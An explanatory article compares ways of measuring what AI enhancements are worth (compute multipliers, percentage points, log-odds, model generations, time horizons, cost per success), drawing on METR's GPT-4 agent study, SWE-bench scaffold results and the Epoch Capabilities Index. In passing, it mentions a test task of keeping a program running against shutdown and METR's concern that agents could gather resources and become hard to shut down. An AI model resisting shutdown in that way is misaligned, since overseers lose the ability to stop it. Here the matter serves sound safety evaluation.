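# Ways to report what an AI enhancement is worth, other than compute multipliers

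## What a compute multiplier reports and what else can be reported

A language model gets most of its ability from pretraining, a long and expensive run in which it learns to predict huge quantities of text. An enhancement is any change that improves the model without repeating that run. Some enhancements are tools. For example, researchers trained a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. Others are changes to the prompt. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user includes a few worked solutions, and the model then writes out its reasoning before it answers. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. One scaffold, AutoGPT, prompts GPT-4 to break a goal into sub-tasks, store them and carry them out. Majority voting is a selection method, in which the model answers the same question many times and submits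 the most common answer. Further training also counts if it stops short of a new pretraining run. Minerva, for example, is an existing model, PaLM, trained further on carefully cleaned mathematics and science papers.

A common way to report what an AI enhancement is worth is a compute multiplier. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and the multiplier is the factor by which it would have to grow to give the same improvement. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used this unit, which they called the compute-equivalent gain, to survey the enhancements that existed at the time.

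They wanted a common unit because benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, do not share one. A ten-point gain might take only a slightly bigger model on an easy test, but a model a hundred times as expensive on a hard one. Some tests measure how badly a model predicts the next word instead of awarding points. A reader therefore cannot compare the results of a search tool tested on trivia with those of a voting scheme tested on algebra. Training compute looked like a good common unit, since earlier research had found that general capability rises fairly regularly with it.

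### The definition, and where the numbers come from

The definition has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score, p, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score, p*, of a model with the same training compute and the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would score p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

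In Davidson and colleagues' toy example, the unenhanced model needs five times the training compute to match the enhanced model's score, so the gain is 5. The definition assumes that all training is compute-optimal, meaning that no smaller amount of compute would have reached the same score.

Step 3 is difficult because it usually concerns a model that nobody has trained. The survey includes no new experiments and relies on other people's published results. Often the best available evidence was a small enhanced model that beat a bigger plain one. In one such case, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the most promising. The pair outscored a model with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times the compute to train. The gain is therefore greater than 26,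 but we can't tell from these results how much greater. Many of the survey's figures are lower bounds like this one.

The other way to find C′ is to draw a line through the scores of plain models of different sizes and read C′ off it. For example, a later improvement to the verifier raised the score on a mathematics test by about 8 points. On the same test, 200 times as much pretraining had raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, a gain of 8 points is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute.

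The multiplier depends heavily on the slope of that line. If the 200-fold increase had raised performance by only 5 points, the same verifier, with the same 8-point improvement, would have a multiplier of 200^(8/5), or roughly 4,800. When Davidson and colleagues fitted such a line for Minerva with majority voting, they got a gain of 6 on a test of school mathematics and 1,200,000 on a harder one. They considered some of these estimates implausibly high and suspected that the straight-line fit was the cause.

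### What the authors concede

The survey acknowledges these problems, and its second look at chain-of-thought prompting illustrates them best. On two sets of arithmetic problems, the prompting improved a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM more than an increase to 540 billion parameters did, which gave a multiplier of about 9. But the largest PaLM had trained on too little text for its size, so the increase in size helped less than it should have and the multiplier was too high. The survey then repeated the comparison with a newer family of models and a different, mostly less mathematical, set of tests. Seven of the eight tests gave multipliers between 1.2 and 2. The eighth gave a meaningless 0.05, because without the prompting the larger model had scored worse than the smaller one. That figure would mean that the prompting did enormous harm, but it raised the larger model's score by more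 than ten points.

A compute-equivalent gain therefore applies to only one task and one model family. Toolformer's gain was above 20 on tests of factual knowledge, but there was none on translation, even though the model could call a translation system. Training with five times the compute tends to help on nearly all tasks, so a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an enhancement as useful overall as that extra training.

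The gain also applies to only one size of model. A compute multiplier is defined as how much more compute the plain model would need, but it could equally be defined as how much compute the enhancement would save at the same score. The two figures differ if the benefit changes with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, compared two neural network designs, the modern Transformer and the older LSTM. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 article from the research group Epoch AI, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 training operations and 26-fold at 30 times that amount. These figures compare designs rather than enhancements, but a multiplier for either is incomplete without the scale at which it was measured.

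Some enhancements have no multiplier. A bare language model takes in text and puts out text. It cannot run a program, read the error message and try again, however much compute went into its training, so C′ does not exist for a task that requires this. This is a serious gap because scaffolds are often built for such tasks. Parsel is a system that splits a programming problem into small functions and searches for versions that work together. The survey gives no figure for it, even though it solved 25.5% of a set of coding problems on which earlier systems had solved at most 14.5%. The only scaffold estimate in the survey's summary table, for a tree-search agent, comes from a coding test that a bare model can also take. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent with another instead, but they had little data for doing so.

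Beside each gain, the survey lists the one-time compute for any further training, as a share of pretraining, and the extra compute for each use. For the verifier with 100 candidate solutions, further training took about 0.05% of the compute used for pretraining, but each answer took 200 times as much compute as before. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many answers one wants. The factor of 200 matters far more to a company serving millions of users than to someone who needs a single demonstration, but the gain of 26 is the same for both. Neither compute figure includes human labour. The improved verifier learned from 800,000 human judgements of single reasoning steps, which would take more than a thousand hours at five seconds each.

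Published results are also biased. Researchers have some incentive to choose tests that make their method look good, and they are more likely to publish a comparison with a bigger model when their method wins. This bias may inflate the highest multipliers the most.

The survey found that most of the enhancements it covered were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. Those figures are now dated because they describe GPT-3, PaLM and their contemporaries. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in a later analysis of agent test results, point out that scaffolds have become significantly more complex since 2023. The measure itself was still in use in August 2025, when Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied it to models trained to reason at length before answering. SaferAI, a group that works on risk assessment,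 tried to extend the 2023 survey into a trend over time but found the data insufficient. It recommended directly studying performance on the benchmarks that matter for dangerous capabilities, without relying on the compute-equivalent gain.

### Four other units

Researchers who measure an enhancement's effect directly still have to choose a unit. Four are in use, and each is a way to compare the enhanced system with a baseline, which is the same model and scaffold without the enhancement.

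| Unit | Formula | Question it answers | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point gain | enhanced score − baseline score | How many more of this test's tasks does the system get right? | Both scores on one test |
| Model-generation equivalent | point gain ÷ gain from moving to a named later model | How much of an upgrade to that model is the enhancement worth? | Both scores, and the later model's score on the same test |
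| Time-horizon multiplier | time horizon with the enhancement ÷ time horizon without it | By what factor does the length of a manageable task grow? | Runs of both systems on tasks of many lengths, and the time skilled people need for each task |
| Cost per success | total spending on all attempts ÷ number of successes | What does one completed task cost? | The price of every attempt, failures included, and a count of successes |

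The point gain is the simplest of the four and needs the least data. It still works when the baseline is zero, while the compute multiplier often does not. If the bare model fails every task and the agent completes 30% of them, the gain is 30 points. Its weakness, which led Davidson and colleagues to look for another measure, is that equal point gains can represent different gains in ability, even within a single test. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a step from 94% to 95% often represents a larger gain in ability than one point in the middle of the scale, so they convert scores to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks the system gets right. In log-odds, the step from 94% to 95% is nearly five times as large as the step from 50% to 51%.

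A model-generation equivalent compares the gain from an enhancement with the gain from one model generation to the next, which readers may already have a feel for. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, compared the effect of OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 with the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and spoke of measuring in units of "GPTs". If an enhancement adds 10 points to a score and the newer model would have added 20, the enhancement is worth half a generation. Like the compute multiplier, this measure is unreliable when the newer model is barely better on the test, because the divisor is close to zero and the ratio can become very large even if the enhancement adds little.

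The time horizon replaces the score with a task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task duration at which a curve fitted to an agent's successes and failures predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. Duration here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes, which is typically several times shorter on the tasks it completes. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon does not apply to every kind of two-hour job.

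Hours are easier to grasp than points, but equal multiples of hours are not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The longest time horizons are hard to measure because there are too few long tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

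Unlike the other measures, cost per success is in money. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines it for a single problem as the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability that the attempt succeeds. A system that succeeds a fifth of the time needs five independent attempts, on average, for one success, so at $1 an attempt, a correct answer costs $5. An enhancement that doubles the success rate to 40% and triples the price of an attempt to $3 gains 20 points, but it raises the cost of a correct answer from $5 to $7.50.

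If the system never succeeds, the cost is infinite. That is reasonable for one problem, but a single unsolvable problem would make the average over a whole test infinite too. Erol and colleagues avoid this by adding a human expert to the options and using the cost of the cheapest option for each problem. The expert's fee is a dollar equivalent, the amount it would cost to have people produce the same result. Readers can also compare the fee with the system's cost to check whether the system is worth using at all.

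The first three units in the table measure how much more a system can do, and cost per success measures what it costs to get something done. The compute-equivalent gain measures ability, although it is easy to mistake for a cost because it is expressed as an amount of training compute. That training was never run, and the actual costs are in the table's other columns.

Ability and cost are hard to separate because many enhancements work by spending more. An agent with a larger token budget, the maximum amount of text it may read and write in one attempt, often scores higher for that reason alone. A gain in points or hours then reflects both the enhancement and the larger budget. METR (2026) concedes that the time-horizon method does not fully specify what an agent may spend on tokens or on computing for experiments. This matters little when agents stop improving at a small fraction of what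 a person would cost, but it matters a good deal when an agent is still improving as its cost approaches the person's wages.

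## GPT-4's post-training and agent tuning, measured in percentage points

The March 2024 study in which METR spoke of "GPTs" reports its main results in percentage points. It covers two enhancements of GPT-4. OpenAI's post-training turned a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions, and METR's own agent tuning added better prompts, more tools and extra computation at each step. METR wanted to estimate roughly how large a safety margin testers need when they check a model for dangerous abilities, since the developer, or someone who steals the model, could improve it before the next test.

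### The experiment

METR used three versions of GPT-4: the raw pretrained model, the first public release and the update of June 2023. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably came from a different pretraining run and would have confused the comparison. It also built four scaffolds of increasing complexity:

- *Basic* reads the model's text as commands and can only run Bash and Python code.
- *Chat* uses OpenAI's chat format and its standard way of calling tools.
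- *All tools* adds file editing, web browsing, vision and tools for structured reasoning, with revised prompts.
- *All tools + RM* has the model propose eight actions at every step, and a reward model picks one. The reward model is a version of the same model that METR trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

The test had 195 tasks in 12 families. The three biggest families were 50 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, 49 tasks from GAIA (a test for AI assistants) and 38 estimation problems to solve without the internet. The smaller families included repairing a faulty server, building a simple web service and keeping a program running while another program tries to shut it down. In families with fewer than ten tasks, each agent attempted every task three times, which tripled the weight of those families. Nine programming puzzles, for example, made up 11% of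 the score instead of 5%. Even so, question answering and reasoning accounted for about 60% of the score, cybersecurity for 2% and machine learning research for 1%.

METR gave each attempt a budget of 500,000 tokens, which it intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs. Success rates had levelled off by that point, so a larger budget would probably have changed them little.

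With the basic scaffold, the raw GPT-4 completed 5±2% of the tasks and the June 2023 version completed 30±6%. METR gives the gain as 26 points, presumably because it subtracted before rounding. The most complex scaffold raised the June version's score by another 8 points, to 38±6%. The gain from post-training was comparable to that from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most complex scaffold.

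A scaffold can also lower a model's score. AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. METR concluded that evaluators should train a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before they test it. It concluded more tentatively that dramatic improvements are hard to get after that, although it still expected substantial room for improvement. Later evidence on scaffolds fits this pattern. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither of the two specialised scaffolds in the title outperformed METR's default ones.

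### How certain the gains are

Percentage points have the advantage of coming with error bars and requiring no assumptions about how ability grows with training compute. METR got its 95% error bars by resampling tasks, which means drawing many random sets from the list, with repeats, and checking how much the score varies.

It described the 8-point gain as not statistically significant. If the two scores were independent, their 6-point margins would combine to about 8.5 points, so the interval around the gain would just include zero. But both agents attempted the same tasks, and agents tend to struggle with the same tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference task by task, which removes the variation that the two agents share. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be about 6 points, and the gain would be significant.

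Related tasks make a result less certain. Seventeen server repairs are weaker evidence than 17 unrelated tasks, because an agent that can do one repair can probably do several others. Miller found that accounting for the relatedness of the questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. METR resampled individual tasks rather than whole families of related tasks, so its error bars may be too narrow.

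How much this matters depends on whether the gain is meant to describe these 195 tasks or agent tasks in general. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A difference between two models can be significant on the benchmark but not in the wider population. The gain from post-training is large enough to avoid this problem. Its margin of error is about 6 points if the scores are independent, and the gain would still be well above zero if that margin were three times as large.

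### Three times as much, or six

In points, post-training was worth about three times as much as agent tuning. In log-odds it was worth about six times as much:

- Post-training: ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.05/0.95) = −0.85 + 2.94 = 2.10
- Agent tuning: ln(0.38/0.62) − ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.49 + 0.85 = 0.36

Put another way, post-training multiplied the odds of success by about 8, and agent tuning multiplied them by 1.4.

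Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, use the same scale to measure how changes in a model's situation affect its behaviour. On that scale, the steps from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% are about the same size, because each roughly doubles the odds.

A theoretical argument also supports using log-odds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models a score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, α is a slope that depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The log-odds of the score are then α(C − D). An enhancement that raises C by a fixed amount therefore adds the same log-odds wherever the model starts, but the number of percentage points it adds depends on the starting score. If α is 1, raising C by 1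 takes a model that starts at 50% to 73%, and one that starts at 5% to 12.5%. Because α differs between tests, log-odds gains from two different tests are not directly comparable. The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues say is not really true.

Percentage points are the better unit for someone with a thousand tasks like these to complete. Post-training adds about 250 completed tasks, and agent tuning adds about 80. Log-odds are better for comparing how much two enhancements improved an agent when they started from different scores, as these two did.

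In an example evaluation protocol, METR (2024) accepts that going from 0% to 10% on a task should count for more than going from 70% to 80%. But it adds that most of its tasks are routine, and that an agent would have to do them reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. An agent that succeeds at each task only 10% of the time is almost certain to fail at a plan that requires dozens of them.

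Which enhancement adds more can change when a job requires several tasks in a row to succeed. If a job has three tasks, each with the average chance of success and independent of the others, the raw model would finish it about 0.01% of the time, the post-trained model 2.7% and the tuned agent 5.5%, so agent tuning adds slightly more than post-training. If instead one success in ten attempts is enough, and someone can recognise it, the chances become 40%, 97% and 99%, and agent tuning adds almost nothing.

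### Floors and ceilings

A test can't show the difference between two models if both are far too weak for it or both are far too strong. Ho and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test on which the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0%, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't help, because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity.

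GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four answers per question, so guessing scores 25%. Its questions make up a fifth of the METR score. If METR kept the four options, an agent that guessed on every GPQA question and failed everything else would score 5% overall. Raw GPT-4 also scored 5% on the entire test, which suggests that it often failed for reasons that had little to do with science or programming.

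METR's (2024) guidelines for getting the best performance out of agents distinguish "spurious" failures from "real" ones. Spurious failures, such as getting a simple format wrong or describing the work instead of doing it, can lower a score a great deal, but a small amount of training fixes them. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. METR based this distinction on its experience with agents and had not tested it experimentally. If much of the 25-point gain came from removing spurious failures, post-training mainly made GPT-4's existing ability usable.

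A baseline near zero also makes the log-odds gain sensitive to small errors in that baseline. The error bar on the raw model's score runs from 3% to 7%. If the post-trained score is held at 30%, the point gain varies only from 23 to 27 over that range, while the log-odds gain varies from 1.7 to 2.6.

GPQA Diamond now has the opposite problem, because the best models have little room to improve on it. GPT-3.5 scores 31%, barely better than guessing, but in September 2026 the best score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking was 95.45%, and 26 models were above 90%. The best model misses only about nine of the 198 questions, so no enhancement could add more than 4.55 points to its score. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

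Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated, meaning the gap between the first and fifth models was small compared with the statistical uncertainty. Larger tests were less likely to be saturated. Log-odds partly correct for the ceiling at 100%, but the step from 95% to 97.5% on GPQA Diamond is only five questions. Also, if a few of the official answers are wrong, the real ceiling is below 100% and the log-odds formula no longer fits.

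### The choice of tasks

METR picked tasks whose difficulty it expected to be informative for its agents. For example, it took somewhat easier questions from GPQA Diamond. For some task families, it first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo on a few tasks and kept the family only if the agent succeeded at least once. This is sensible, because a task that every agent fails can't show a difference between them. But leaving such tasks out also raises the average gain, because they would have contributed zero.

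If the test also contained a second set of tasks, with the same total weight as the real one, and each added task was either failed by every agent or completed by every agent, the difference in percentage points between any two agents' scores would be halved.

| Tasks in the test | Post-training, points | Agent tuning, points | Post-training, log-odds | Agent tuning, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
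| The real set | 25 | 8 | 2.10 | 0.36 |
| With impossible tasks added | 12.5 | 4 | 1.93 | 0.28 |
| With trivial tasks added | 12.5 | 4 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

Both percentage-point gains halve whether the extra tasks are impossible or trivial, and post-training remains worth about three times as much as agent tuning. The log-odds gain from post-training hardly changes when the extra tasks are impossible, but when they are trivial it falls by three quarters, from about six times the agent-tuning gain to slightly under three times. So log-odds gains still depend on which tasks are chosen, and the "six times" above is partly due to how few easy tasks the test contained.

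The problem comes from converting an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends fitting a log-odds model to the individual results, with separate levels for tasks and groups of tasks, instead of averaging first. The METR protocol uses a simpler method, grouping tasks by how long they take a person and giving every group the same weight, so that adding more easy tasks to an easy group should not change the score. According to the protocol, raw percentages would be evenly spaced only if the tasks were spread uniformly over the range of difficulty.

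The trial runs may also have favoured some agents over others. Families were kept if a post-trained relative of GPT-4 had some success on them, and those families probably suit the post-trained GPT-4 better than the raw model. Järviniemi and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own field. If researchers adjust a test until one particular setup produces a result, any later change to the setup will tend to weaken that result.

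### Reasons the figures could be wrong

METR says its estimates could be too high because of task selection and because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. If more work on prompts had brought the raw model to, say, 10%, the gain from post-training would have been 20 points, or 1.35 in log-odds. Better prompts are an enhancement too, so part of the gain would have shifted from post-training to prompting.

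The estimates could also be too low for other reasons. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, which OpenAI may have done less to train, and that would leave more room for easy improvements. METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and full access to the model might have allowed much larger gains. METR also left out some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations.

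The gain in percentage points doesn't account for the resources used to achieve it. The reward model has to read everything the agent reads, so the most complex scaffold uses about twice as many tokens for the same number of steps. Because METR did not tell the agents their token budget, it could calculate afterwards how often each would have succeeded with a smaller budget. Comparing the two scaffolds at equal token use is fairer than comparing them at the full 500,000-token budget, but it still leaves out the human ratings and the months of development.

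The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo is also biased. METR developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 and then transferred them to the older model, which might have done better if METR had put as much work into techniques for it. The gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 may therefore look too large, and the gain from post-training may look too small as a fraction of it.

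## Coding scaffolds on SWE-bench, measured in model generations

METR compared the gain from GPT-4's post-training with the gain from moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. The same method works for scaffolds, with the scaffold's gain divided by the gain from moving to a later model. For a fair comparison, the later model must be tested on the same tasks in the baseline scaffold, without the enhancement. Most compute multipliers rely on a hypothetical model, whereas anyone with access to the later model can test it. The method also covers tasks that a model cannot attempt without a scaffold, because the later model gets one too.

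SWE-bench Verified tests coding agents on 500 real problem reports from twelve Python projects on GitHub. The agent has to find the fault and edit the code, and hidden tests check the repair. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for many pairs of model and scaffold. The results below are for models that Anthropic released in 2024 and 2025, so they are historical. By June 2026, when the survey appeared, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of the problems in a minimal scaffold.

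| Model | Scaffold | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent plus tools | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | PatchPilot | 53.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-agent plus tools | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-agent plus tools | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | SWE-agent plus tools | 73.2% |

SWE-agent plus tools lets the model use a command line and editing tools in a loop. PatchPilot imposes more structure, with separate stages for reproducing the fault, locating it, repairing it and checking the repair. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in SWE-agent plus tools adds 73.2 − 49.0 = 24.2 points. The value of PatchPilot then depends on which scaffold it replaces:

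- Instead of SWE-agent: (53.6 − 33.6)/24.2 = 20/24.2 = 0.83 generations
- Instead of SWE-agent plus tools: (53.6 − 49.0)/24.2 = 4.6/24.2 = 0.19 generations

In log-odds the ratios are 0.79 and 0.18, almost the same, because none of these scores is near 0% or 100%.

### A model change inside the scaffold gain

The 0.83 is too high, because the model changed along with the scaffold. The survey labels the 33.6% result with the date 20 June 2024, the release date of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released a better model under the same name that October, and the survey's notes assign the other Claude 3.5 Sonnet results to the October version wherever they specify one. Some of the 20 points therefore came from Anthropic's update. The divisor is also wrong, because it should be the gain from running Opus 4 in plain SWE-agent, but the survey has no such result.

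Guo and colleagues warn that their table is not a controlled experiment. The results come from different reports, which did not always use the same model version, reasoning setting or number of retries.

The figure of 0.19 is more trustworthy, but it is based on only 23 extra problems solved. If the two scores were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 4.6-point gain would be about 6 points, so PatchPilot might be worth anywhere from nothing to nearly half a generation. Comparing the results problem by problem would probably narrow that range.

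Scaffolds can still have a substantial effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the problems with SWE-agent and 38.8% with Agentless, a scaffold that follows a fixed sequence of steps rather than an open-ended loop. That is a gain of 15.6 points with what was at least nominally the same model.

### Unequal generations

Model generations are an easy unit to understand, but upgrades vary a lot in size. PatchPilot's 4.6-point gain equals 0.32 of the upgrade to Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 0.19 of the upgrade to Opus 4. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out on the same day and scored 0.8 points apart. If someone counted Opus 4 as the next generation, a scaffold that added 4.6 points to Sonnet 4 would be worth nearly six generations.

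Another problem with comparing models from different developers is that they have different strengths. With SWE-agent, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 10.4 points, so moving GPT-4o from SWE-agent to Agentless was worth 1.5 times as much as replacing GPT-4o with Claude. The gap could be much smaller on a test of something other than coding. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tend to do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and worse on a test that involves images.

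Later models also have some earlier enhancements built in. According to Guo and colleagues, developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors, which scaffolds used to organise. Part of the gain from a new model is therefore the same kind of gain a scaffold gives an old one. This may also be why elaborate scaffolds add less to newer models. With Claude Opus 4.5, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python scored 76.8%, and OpenHands, a far larger system, scored 77.6%. The small scaffold's score was partly due to extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. At a medium reasoning setting, the small scaffold scored 74.4%.

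### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring models on many tests at once can give a steadier unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with an S-shaped curve, taken from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, that predicts a score from the model's capability, the test's difficulty and a slope.

For that paper, Ho and colleagues gathered 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three or fewer results. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then used a standard least-squares program to adjust them all together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The models do not all have to take the same tests. If models A and B took an easy test, and B and C took a hard one, A and C can be compared through B. The fit does not use release dates or training compute.

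The data alone do not determine where the scale starts or how big a unit is. For example, adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of one easy test, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In principle, a 10-point step represents the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale, and the scale has no maximum.

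The index gives a rough estimate of how much the October update contributed to PatchPilot's 20 points. In a table from late 2025, Epoch AI put the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.0, the October version at 133.6, and Opus 4 at 138.4 without extended thinking and 139.9 with it. The October update added 3.6 index points, more than half the gain from the later upgrade to Opus 4. If each index point added as much to the SWE-bench score in both upgrades, the October update would account for 14 to 18 of the 20 points, leaving 2 to 6 for PatchPilot. That is consistent with the 4.6 points from the better comparison.

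This is only a rough check, because an index point doesn't always correspond to the same number of SWE-bench points. The June Claude scored at most 1.6 index points above GPT-4o but solved 10.4 percentage points more of the problems in the same scaffold.

PatchPilot's own gain, measured in log-odds, is 18% of the gap between the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4, which converts to about 1 index point.

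The index allows a direct comparison for some enhancements because Epoch AI lists the same model at several reasoning settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 136.2 without extended thinking and 139.2 with a 64,000-token thinking budget. Moving from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, both without extended thinking, would have added 2.1 points. Extended thinking with that budget was therefore worth 1.4 such upgrades.

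Scaffolds are harder to place on the index. Many of its input scores come from outside sources, which often test different models in different scaffolds, so a model's index value already includes some scaffold effects. Epoch AI also requires results on at least four benchmarks, but a new coding scaffold may have results on only one.

*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, adapts the index to rate agents instead of models. Each agent, a model with its scaffold, gets one strength rating on a scale where 10 points equal one unit of log-odds. The fit also uses how far each run finished above or below a human reference solution, so a near miss counts for more than a complete failure. Researchers could use this method to rate one model in two scaffolds and report the difference.

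### Months behind the frontier

Index points mean little to most readers, but converting them into time can make them easier to understand. An analyst draws a line through the index values of the best models at each date and finds when the line reached a given value. A model that matches the best models of six months ago is six months behind the frontier. The same approach can convert falling prices into years of progress.

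On Ho and colleagues' original scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months of progress. The upgrade from the October Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 was 0.29 units. PatchPilot's share of that upgrade is about 0.05 units, or roughly one month of progress.

Months are a useful unit for someone who wants to know how soon ordinary models will match what an enhanced model can do today. But the length of the lag depends on how fast the frontier is moving. When Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace, they found that the frontier advanced by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. PatchPilot is worth 1.7 months at the earlier pace and 0.9 at the later one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar acceleration, of 90%, also in April 2024.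 A figure in months therefore needs a date and a stated rate of progress.

### An index gap restated as a generation

In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic research, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) use index points and model generations together to measure how outdated the models in published evaluations are. From 112,303 candidate records, they identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. For 12,668 of these, they could calculate a gap, the index value of the best public model at the time of testing minus that of the model in the paper. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it was growing by 4.07 points a year.

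The paper compares this gap of 10.45 with the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) to Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). The gap is 10.45/7.9, or 1.3 times that step. The paper also notes that the step spans one major version and one model tier, so readers can judge how big a "generation" is.

The result depends heavily on when the tests took place, and most papers don't state the date. Among the 746 papers that do and that tested a model with an index value, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or 0.45 of the same step. Perhaps papers that report dates also tend to use newer models, or perhaps the estimated dates are too late. Either way, the conclusion that the typical paper lags behind the frontier is safer than the estimate that it lags by 1.3 generations.

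Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, so its scores also change between versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget was 10.8 points below GPT-5 in Epoch AI's late-2025 table, but 8.0 points below in the audit's figures. That difference is enough to change a generation equivalent noticeably.

The gap in index points covers only the choice of model. Gringras and Salahshoor track missing information about reasoning settings, tools and scaffolds separately. As an illustration, they multiply estimates of how much capability remains when a tester leaves out each of these, and get about 12% of the frontier. Their scaffold factor of 0.53 matches the ratio of 33.6% to 63.2% in the SWE-bench results above but, as they disclose, it also reflects a change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. PatchPilot and SWE-agent plus tools, which probably ran the same version of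 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, give a ratio of 49.0% to 53.6%, or 0.91. The tools factor of 0.69 compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o in the same scaffold, so it may mostly reflect the difference between the two models.

### A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3

Another difficulty is that some enhanced systems built on current models now reach the top of the test's scale. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. The standard setup is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The adapted setup uses the developer's own features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressing long conversations.

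*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one, a gain of 29.7 points. If OpenAI's next model scored 85% in the standard setup, a gain of 14.7 points, the adapted setup would be worth 29.7/14.7, or about two generations. That would be a lower bound, because a system that solves every game might also have solved harder ones, which the test doesn't include. If the next model scored 100% in the standard setup, the ratio would be 1, but it would not be a lower bound, because nobody could tell which of the two systems was better.

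A comparison with a rival's model is no more reliable. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the standard setup, so the adapted setup is worth at least 2.7 times the step from GPT-6.2 Astra to Fable. But *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the two models are level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the step would be zero and the ratio would have no upper limit.

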